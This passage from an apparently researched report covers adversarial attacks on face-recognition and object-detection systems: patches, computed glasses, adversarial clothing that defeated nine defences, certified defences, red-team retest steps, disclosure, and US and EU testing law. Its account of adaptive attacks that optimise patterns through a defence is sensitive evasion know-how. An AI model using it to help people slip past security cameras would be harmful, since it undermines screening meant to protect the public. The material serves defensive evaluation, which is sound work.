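The assumption about patch size is the main weakness. Overestimating the size does little harm, but a patch larger than the stated size voids the guarantee. A second patch also voids it, unless the owner has allowed for one. A patterned shirt can easily fill a quarter of a picture cropped around its wearer, and PatchCleanser could give its guarantee for only 20.5% of pictures against a patch that large.

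*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for the same 2% patch with a single round of masking. That figure deserves some caution because the paper's theorems prove that six masks cover each possible patch position, but not that the vote among the masked copies returns the right label. The software looks for a label that appears exactly six times and otherwise takes the majority, so a wrong majority could win if a seventh copy kept the right label. By the paper's formula, this setting also needs 1,176 masked copies of each picture.

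These percentages describe test pictures whose correct labels are known, but an operator wants to know whether the picture on the screen is safe. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods cannot certify a picture whose label a patch has already changed, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original label and breaks the agreement that certification requires. Their method uses up to four masks at once and can certify some of these pictures. It reached 35.1% on ImageNet with a patch 16 pixels wide, where an earlier method certified none. It still assumes that the attacker used only one patch.

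Some defences guarantee only a warning of an attack. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), they often have to call on a fallback. At the gate, the fallback is the guard, and an attacker could exhaust the guard by sending in people wearing loud patterns to set off warnings.

Guarantees are weaker for pictures with several objects. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies a precision of 56% when the software has to find half of the labels in each picture. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, two certified defences for detectors scored 68 to 71 against a single patch, while NutNet scored 86 to 87. However, the attacker in that test had not prepared for any of the defences, and a guarantee is most useful against an attacker who has.

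### Comparing sensors and checking tracks

A thermal camera or radar can back up the visible-light camera, but the service has to buy the second sensor and align the two views so that the software compares the same person in both. It also has to choose how to combine the two sensors' detections. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of people and raises 20 false alarms a day, and their errors are independent.

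| Rule | People missed | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Either camera can raise an alert | 1% | Up to 40 |
| Both cameras must agree | 19% | Very few |

The first rule suits a gate where a miss is the worst error. But the 1% figure assumes the two cameras fail independently, which would not hold for a garment made to fool both. Hot weather can also make the thermal camera less reliable, since a person stands out less against a wall at skin temperature.

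*From Vulnerability to Robustness* describes a related check for cameras that also measure depth. The check compares each input's features with the average for the label the model chose, and flags inputs that are too far from that average.

Software can check tracks without an extra sensor. A person's path should end at an exit or behind something solid, so the software can flag any path that stops in the open. Crowds will cause false flags. If crowding breaks 2% of paths and 3,000 people walk through each day, somebody has to review 60 clips a day. The flags can also select frames for a slow defence such as PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues suggest running on only some frames of a video. At 0.67 seconds per frame, checking ten frames from each of the 60 clips would take about seven minutes of computing.

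The track check cannot help if the detector never found the person, because there is no path to break. It can also miss a swap between two people, which leaves no gap, though a sudden change in clothing colour or walking speed along one path may reveal the swap. The red team can test the check on its recorded walks by counting how many real attacks and ordinary visitors it flags.

### Presentation attack detection for faces

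Presentation attack detection is software that tries to tell a live, genuine face from a photograph, a screen or a mask held up to the camera. It may look for the texture of paper, the depth of a real head or the way skin reflects infrared light. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for it:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine.
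- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces that it flags as attacks.

Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of artefact. If the software accepts 5 of 100 printed photographs and 30 of 100 silicone masks, the rates are 5% and 30%. Averaging them to 17.5% would hide the software's weakness to masks, which an attacker would choose to exploit. The BPCER measures how often the software wrongly flags genuine visitors. At 2%, it would flag about 60 of the gate's 3,000 daily visitors, and a stricter setting that stopped more masks would also flag more genuine visitors.

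This software suits an unattended passport gate better than a watchlist camera. Someone who evades recognition by wearing glasses with a computed pattern still has a live, genuine face, and the software may correctly accept it. The standard calls such a person a concealer and defines a separate measure for concealers, the share of attempts in which the system fails to match them.

Software can also find and cover patches on a face. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* describes one such system, RADAP. Covering a pattern should work better against impersonation, where the pattern creates the resemblance, than against dodging, because a dodger's glasses still hide the same part of the face after the software paints over them.

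At a staffed gate, the guard can ask visitors to take off glasses and scarves and look at the camera again. This takes a few seconds per person and works against plain frames as well as frames with a computed adversarial pattern. It doesn't work against make-up, and the service may have to make exceptions for medical or religious reasons.

### One outfit against nine defences

Many defences looked strong because their developers tested them with patches made for an undefended model. An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the computation:

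*P*\* = arg min over *P* of E[ *L*(*f*(*D*(*A*(*P*, *x*, *t*)))) ]

This is the earlier formula for a printed patch, without its printing penalties and with the defence *D* added. If *D* dampens sharp changes in colour, for example, the program finds a smoother pattern. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, which defeats a simple attack. The attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation while computing the pattern, then test the result on the real defence.

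In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the model. It worked fairly well against a patch of the usual size, even one designed to defeat it, but no longer helped when they made the patch 1.5 times as wide.

A board that large is too big to walk around with, so the team turned to clothes. They computed a texture for a simulated person, shifting it slightly at each step of the computation to allow for bodies of different shapes. They computed one outfit on the undefended detector and another on three versions together: the undefended one, one with adversarial training and one with FNC. They printed the textures on cloth and had it tailored into shirts and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of the camera. The table shows the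 share of frames in which Faster R-CNN missed them.

| Defence | How it works | Outfit made on the undefended detector | Outfit made on three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint noise | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD | Covers areas of dense detail | 25% | 70% |
| UDF | Adds a protective frame to the picture | 73% | 81% |
| LGS | Dampens sharp changes | 28% | 83% |
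| Jedi | Repaints areas of dense detail | 79% | 88% |
| APE | Finds and limits unusual signals in the model | 92% | 95% |
| SAC | Outlines patches and removes them | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches | 96% | 96% |
| FNC | Limits strong signals in the model | 95% | 98% |

Another outfit, made specifically against the adversarially trained detector, raised the detector's miss rate from 5% to 77%. A tester with only the first outfit would have concluded that adversarial training had almost solved the problem. The joint outfit also beat seven defences that the team had not used in computing it, although several had hardly worked against the first outfit.

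The percentages are consistent with a total of 128 frames, and both wearers were young and between 178 and 188 cm tall, so the exact rates could be quite different for other people. But the jump from 5% to 77% is too large for such differences to explain.

Zhang and colleagues did not test PBCAT. The adversarial training in their table is the "faint noise only" method from Li and colleagues' comparison, where it scored 30.5 and 39.6 against the two kinds of clothing. In Zhang and colleagues' digital tests, a texture that did not have to look natural or repeat cut that method's score to 6. PBCAT's scores of 56 to 60 might also fall against such a texture. PBCAT is probably the most promising repair for a detector at present, but an agency should test it against this attack before relying on those scores.

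The two 2025 studies also disagree about Jedi. Zheng and colleagues count it among the defences that are hard to attack adaptively, because a pattern with less detail should also be weaker. Yet the joint outfit beat Jedi in 88% of frames, even though it wasn't computed against that defence. A large garment may stay effective with less detail better than a small patch does.

### Steps for retesting a repair

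A repair should be attacked by people who didn't build it, because its builders are likely to try only the attacks they have already thought of.

1. Write down what the repair assumes, such as one patch of at most a certain size, and freeze the software version.
2. Repeat the clean baseline. Record misses, false alerts and time per frame, because a repair can make any of them worse.
3. Repeat every earlier attack, including the plain disguises.
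4. Give the attackers the repaired model and the code of the defence, and have them compute new patterns with the defence included. If the defence has random steps, they should average over many runs.
5. Break each assumption on purpose, with a larger pattern, a smoother one, a natural-looking one or two at once.
6. Check that the attack software works. It should beat the undefended model, and more computing time or a larger pattern should not make it weaker. If random guessing beats it, the software is faulty.
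7. Attack the defence itself. Try to make it cover an innocent person, raise constant warnings or slow the system down.
8. Print the best patterns and repeat the physical trial, with as many walks as the original plan required.

The service should decide in advance how long the attackers will have, for example the same number of working days as in the original test, because a repair that withstands two days of attack may still fail within two months. If the team repairs the system again after a failure, it has to restart from the first step, because the new repair may have reopened an old weakness.

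### What a human reviewer can catch

People easily notice a brightly patterned shirt, but a hiding attack may keep the system from ever showing them the image. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* points out that attackers can also disguise patches as logos, signs or graffiti. A reviewer might ignore those.

The service therefore needs a way to choose pictures without relying on the detector. A turnstile at the gate could provide one. If it counts 3,000 people in a day and the software finds faces for only 2,940, a reviewer can check the 60 moments when the turnstile counted someone but the software found no face. At ten seconds each, that takes ten minutes. A random sample of 60 visitors would have only a 2% chance of including any particular intruder.

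Dodging is harder for a reviewer to catch, because nobody can compare 3,000 visitors with 500 watchlist photographs by eye. A guard can notice strange glasses, so human review is a good safeguard against conspicuous patterns. It is a poor safeguard against an ordinary scarf, which doesn't stand out, because the guard can't be expected to recognise the person wearing it.

### Ranking and recording the findings

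An attack with a lower success rate can be more urgent to repair if people attempt it more often. Suppose the service expects three attempts a year by people wearing plain frames and one every four years by people wearing computed glasses.

| Disguise | Attempts per year | Missed by the camera | Expected misses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain frames | 3 | 10% | 0.30 |
| Computed glasses | 0.25 | 20% | 0.05 |

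The plain frames should come first, even though the computed glasses work twice as often. The attempt figures are guesses, so the team should check whether different guesses would change the order. A single entry by a hostile state's agent might also do far more harm than several by petty criminals.

Software security has common tools for this work, including CVSS, which scores severity, and CVE, a public list that gives each known flaw an identifier. These tools don't fit findings about models well. Musser and colleagues point out that a weakness may disappear at the next retraining or exist only in one customer's version. It may also be unclear what counts as a weakness, since sunglasses can interfere with face recognition but people wear them for ordinary reasons.

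A useful record of a weakness gives the software version, match threshold, camera, distance and lighting, along with the number of attempts and successes. It names the person responsible for the repair and the date of the retest. It should also state whether the service has removed the weakness, reduced it or accepted it, because an official may otherwise assume that a weakness marked "closed" has been fixed.

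### Disclosure or secrecy

Musser and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI arrange to share information about attacks. The case for sharing is strong in face recognition because many agencies license the same few feature extractors. If one agency keeps quiet about a weakness, the others stay exposed and the supplier has no reason to repair it. Secrecy also makes it easy for officials to hide an embarrassing result.

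The case for secrecy is that anyone with the file can print a working pattern the same day, while the supplier may need months to retrain and test the model. An intelligence service may also want secrecy because the same weakness might work against an opponent's cameras. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret.

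Keeping a weakness secret protects a system for less time than it seems to, because an opponent may find the same weakness independently. Attacks often transfer between models, and even private individuals such as Swearingen can now search for patterns on a large scale.

The service can avoid most of this conflict by separating the finding from the disguise. The supplier needs everything, including the pattern, under an agreement that sets a deadline for the repair. Other agencies that use the product need to know which versions are affected, how often the attack works and what they can do in the meantime, such as asking visitors to remove their glasses. They don't need the pattern file. The service can tell the public that the weakness exists once a repair is in place, or once the deadline has passed and the supplier has done nothing. The decision is harder when nobody can repair the weakness,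 because publishing it helps attackers at once, but never publishing it lets other buyers install a system that the service knows is unsafe.

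## Deciding whether the system may be deployed

In the invented trial at the gate, 18 of 60 volunteers (30%) in computed glasses got past both the camera and the guard. The plan allows at most 10%, so the service cannot deploy the system as it stands. An official still has to decide whether to change how the guards use the camera, have the supplier repair the software, or return the system.

### Four possible decisions

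For the next trial, the service sends 180 people through the gate in each disguise, one walk each. At most 11 of the 180 may get in with any one disguise, because with 12 or more the service could not be 95% confident that the true rate of entry is 10% or lower.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deploy | At most 11 of 180 people get in with any disguise, every entry leaves a recording, and the system raises no more than ten false alerts a day |
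| Deploy with limits | The system meets the same thresholds, but only while the guards enforce a stated rule |
| Repair | A disguise fails under every rule the guards could enforce, and the supplier offers a specific fix by a fixed date |
| Reject | The supplier offers no fix, or the repaired version also fails |

The original plan did not limit false alerts, so the supplier could pass the test by lowering the match threshold until the camera flagged a large share of visitors.

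A limit on use counts only if the team tests the system with that limit in force. Suppose the guards now ask everyone to take off glasses, hats and scarves, and the trial gives these results.

| Disguise | People who got in | Highest rate that fits the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed glasses, taken off at the gate | 5 of 180 | 6% | Pass |
| Scarf and cap, taken off at the gate | 7 of 180 | 7% | Pass |
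| Make-up | 14 of 180 | 12% | Fail |

The plan requires the team to rule out a rate above 10%, and a result of 14 of 180 does not do that, even though it is only 7.8%. Repeating the trial until the system passes would defeat this rule, because a system with a true rate of exactly 10% would have about a 5% chance of passing one trial but about a 21% chance of passing at least one of five. Each version of the system should therefore get one trial, with its size fixed in advance.

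The system needs to be repaired because of the make-up result. One option is to lower the match threshold from 0.50, as far as the limit of ten false alerts a day allows.

The official who signs the approval should not be the person who bought the system. The approval should list the software version, match threshold, camera, rules for the guards and expiry date. It should also repeat the plan's list of what the team did not test.

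### What American law requires

The main American law on testing intelligence models is Section 6603 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025, Public Law 119-60). It requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another designated officer, to establish testing standards "in proportion to risk". The standards must cover common uses, including object detection and object recognition, but the law sets no pass mark.

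One detector could need two different thresholds if they are set in proportion to risk. A few misses may not matter when an agency uses the detector to count lorries at a depot for a monthly report, but both misses and false detections can lead to deaths when a commander uses it to choose targets.

The section lists nine qualities for the standards to measure: performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. It does not list resistance to attack. An official could interpret "trustworthiness" to include it, since NIST counts security and resilience among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. But a supplier could argue that good results on ordinary images are enough, and the wording does not clearly rule that out.

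Section 6603 also requires standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before buying them. This environment would help agencies test models against digital attacks and search for backdoors, but it would not help with physical trials.

The law sets no deadline for the testing standards, and no standards issued under it appear to be public as of 8 December 2026. An agency buying a detector now may have to write its own attack requirements into the contract.

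Several other sections affect testing. The table's entries for sections numbered in the 6600s come from the law's text, and the rest come from the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

| Section | Requirement | Possible use to a red team |
|---|---|---|
| 1507 | The Pentagon may not abolish certain red teams that support operational tests without certifying specified matters to Congress | Keeps experienced testers in place |
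| 1512 | The Pentagon must write a security policy for all its AI, covering risks such as data poisoning | Could justify a search for backdoors |
| 1513 | The Pentagon must develop physical and cyber security requirements for buying AI | Could put security duties into contracts |
| 1533 | A Pentagon team must write a common framework with performance standards, test procedures and security requirements | Could supply a shared pass mark |
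| 6601 | The National Security Agency (NSA) must write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states | Could make white-box attacks and backdoors less likely |
| 6602 | Intelligence agencies must track how their AI performs, and get model contract terms on data rights | Could help testers obtain training data |

Section 1507 protects red teams from abolition but does not require anyone to act on their findings. Section 6602 directs agencies to promote the sharing of code and model weights, so a weakness in one popular detector could spread to several agencies. The section does not mention sharing test results, which would help the agencies that receive the model.

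Section 6603 applies only to the intelligence community. NGA, which runs Maven's detectors, is an intelligence agency, but the Maven Smart System that displays their output belongs to the Pentagon. The detectors and the display system may therefore fall under different standards, and NGA and the Pentagon could each assume that the other has tested for attacks.

### Where the 2027 intelligence bill stands

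The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported in May, lists two kinds of attacks on models, evasion and poisoning, among AI security vulnerabilities in Section 710. The section addresses how the government should handle the disclosure of such vulnerabilities, but it does not require tests for them.

Other parts of the bill are closer to a deployment decision:

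- Section 703 would have the chief AI officers review each agency's test methods, so that the methods keep up with the systems under test. It would also create a process for tracking incidents that compromise an AI system.
- Section 704 would open a test-bed at the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, where researchers could test suppliers' models before deployment if the suppliers agree.
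- Section 705 would require a report to Congress every 180 days on new uses of AI that agencies are considering. Each report would list the tests already done, the tests still needed and whether the agencies can pay for them.

Section 705 could expose a rushed deployment, because an agency would have to admit in writing that tests were missing. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) states that Congress should get these reports before deployment, but they would be classified, so outsiders could not check them. It is also unclear whether evading a camera by wearing a patterned coat would count as an incident under section 703, since nobody has broken into the system.

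The House intelligence committee approved its own version in July. According to ExecutiveGov, that version would expand the NSA centre and establish a chief AI officer to coordinate strategy across the agencies.

On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which includes the intelligence bill as Division F. Smith (2026) reported that evening in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on the bill the next day, but that the House and Senate appeared to be "on different paths". The Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with other legislation, including a government funding measure. The intelligence bill was therefore not yet law, and its final AI provisions may differ from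 the Senate committee's May text.

### NGA's accreditation of vision models

In 2024, NGA started a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. The pilot aimed to create a new government standard for assessing the robustness and reliability of vision models, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024).

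By May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to join a 90-day accreditation process. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that accreditation could help companies compete for contracts, because buyers would regard their models as vetted for operational use.

Public descriptions do not establish whether the 90 days include attacks on the model. In its announcement of the pilot, NGA (2024) said that accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". The word "robustness" is weak evidence that attacks are included, because assessors who examine how a company builds and tests its model could approve one with careful procedures that never tested its model against a camouflage net. NGA also describes the pilot as a way to ensure reliability, safety and trustworthiness through a standard framework,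 but that does not settle the question either.

Reviewing procedures is still useful. Good records make training data easier to check for poisoned pictures, and a company that already runs attacks can share the results. But a buyer should ask an accredited supplier which attacks the assessors tried, on which version of the model and at what image resolution. If they tried none, the buyer's red team has to start from the beginning. The service using face recognition at the gate would also learn nothing about that system from an accreditation for overhead imagery.

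### The European duty and its exemption

The European Union's AI Act addresses attacks more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include those that identify people remotely by their faces, to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The Act sets no maximum success rate for an attack, so a tester in Europe still needs a limit like the gate's 10%.

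Under the text adopted in 2024, these duties apply to such uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027. A buyer can avoid depending on the timetable by writing the same duties into the contract.

Article 2 exempts systems that their owners use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the gate were in Europe and only an intelligence service used the camera, the robustness duty would not apply. If police also used the camera for ordinary criminal cases, the exemption would not cover that use. A supplier that sells one product to both police forces and intelligence services has to meet the duty, so an exempt service may be able to get the supplier's test records by asking for them.

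The exemption protects secrets and leaves security to national governments, but it removes the duty to resist attacks from the systems that face the most capable attackers. Section 6603 of the American law, by contrast, specifically covers intelligence agencies but doesn't include that duty.

### Is waiting more dangerous than deploying?

Pierson thinks slow adoption is the greater danger. On this view, the United States has plenty of oversight and too little working software, and recommendations that begin with governance "begin in the wrong place". Pierson compares the situation with 1940, when France had more tanks than Germany but lost in six weeks because Germany had organised its forces around a new way of fighting.

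Pierson also argues that approval procedures freeze a model as if it were finished software. Pierson wants agencies to approve computer vision as a "living capability", with retraining and monitoring built into the original approval. Each project would have an operational sponsor, criteria for entering service and a termination date. Pierson adds that agencies often expect software to be accurate, explainable and resistant to manipulation all at once, a higher standard than they apply to human analysts.

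A system that fails its test can still be better than what the service has now, so delaying deployment for a long retest can do harm. At the gate, the retest involves three disguises and 540 walks, which would take 180 working days, or about eight months, at the earlier pace of three walks a day. Suppose that guards with only a printed sheet of photographs would stop two of the ten listed people who come each year, while the camera in its present state would stop seven. Waiting eight months would then let in about three more listed people than deploying the camera now.

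The same is true of the earlier search for missile launchers, where the detector still found 10 of the 20 concealed launchers in 10,000 images. If analysts could check only 1,000 images and chose them at random, they would find about two. Skilled analysts would choose better, but the detector might still find more.

The reason to test a detector before deployment is that manual scanning may no longer back it up. A detector that works alongside analysts can add discoveries even when an opponent deceives it. But Pierson wants software to do the first screening by default and manual scanning to require a justification, which would remove that backup. Human teams can also miss a launcher, but different analysts make different mistakes, while every copy of one model is likely to miss the same pattern.

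Pierson calls the technology mature but gives no error rates for detectors under attack. The example of China shows fast deployment but doesn't show how well the Chinese systems resist deception. Pierson also acknowledges that rapid deployment in Israel caused controversy over accountability and civilian harm, and that targeting requires models validated across sensors, conditions and time. However, RAND doubts that attacks designed to hide objects are practical in the field, which weakens the case for delaying every detector until it has passed every possible test.

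The service could resolve much of the disagreement by separating using a system from relying on it. The gate camera could run during the eight-month trial while the guards continue all their existing checks. The service would then apply the 10% rule to decide when it may drop any of those checks. This keeps most of the benefit of early use and tests the system under real conditions.

Guards may become less attentive once they have a camera, and may treat the absence of an alert as proof that a visitor is harmless. The team can measure this by comparing how many listed volunteers the guards stop with the camera off and with it on but raising no alerts. If the guards stop far fewer with the camera on, using it as an extra check is less safe than it looks.

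This arrangement is not suitable for a system that selects targets, because a false detection can lead to a strike before the trial is finished. The service should test such a system before deploying it, and use recorded missions for the early trials.

### What should trigger a retest

An approval applies to one version of the system in one setting. The service should decide in advance which changes suspend the approval and which need only a quick check.

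| Change or event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates or retrains a model | Clean baseline, recorded attacks, and new patterns computed on the new version |
| The service changes the match threshold or alert rule | Recorded walks of volunteers and strangers, with the new setting |
| Somebody replaces the camera or lamps, or changes the video compression | Clean baseline and a physical trial of the best disguises |
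| The watchlist grows substantially | False-alert count, then the disguises if the service raises the threshold |
| The guards' instructions or staffing change | Walks with the guards |
| A new attack appears, or another agency reports a weakness | That attack, on a computer first |
| A listed person gets in | Every stage that could have failed, with extra checks at the gate until the team finds the cause |
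| A year passes | The full trial, with at least some new attackers |

If the watchlist grew from 500 to 5,000 people, false alerts would rise from about three a day to about 30. The service would have to raise the match threshold to get back below its limit of ten a day, so it would need new disguise trials even if the software stayed the same.

If a supplier retrains its model every month, the team cannot repeat an eight-month trial for each version. It can instead replay its recordings overnight and give an attacker a few days to compute new patterns. Replaying old attacks is not enough, as Zhang and colleagues' adversarial clothes showed. If the new patterns work noticeably better in computer tests than the old ones did, the service should keep the previous version in use until the team has tried the new patterns at the gate.

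The EU Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the supplier planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption resembles Pierson's proposal to build retraining into the approval, and it is reasonable if the documents also specify the attacks that each new version has to withstand.

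Monitoring can reveal problems that aren't explained by any announced change. The service could send one disguised volunteer through the gate each week and order a retest if three or more of the last 20 got in. If the true rate at which disguised volunteers get in is 5%, a given set of 20 walks has about an 8% chance of triggering an unnecessary retest. If the rate has risen to 20%, the chance of a retest is about 79%, but collecting the 20 walks takes nearly five months.

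The turnstile count reacts faster. The number of visitors without a detected face is usually 60 a day and should rarely exceed 85 by chance. A higher count may mean that the lens is dirty, an update has gone wrong or a disguise has become popular. One intruder would not change the count noticeably, so the daily review of those recordings has to continue.

The approval should name a person who will receive these numbers and has the authority to act on them. It should also specify what happens if the approval expires before a retest. In that case, the camera at the gate could stay on, but the guards would resume every check they made before it was installed.
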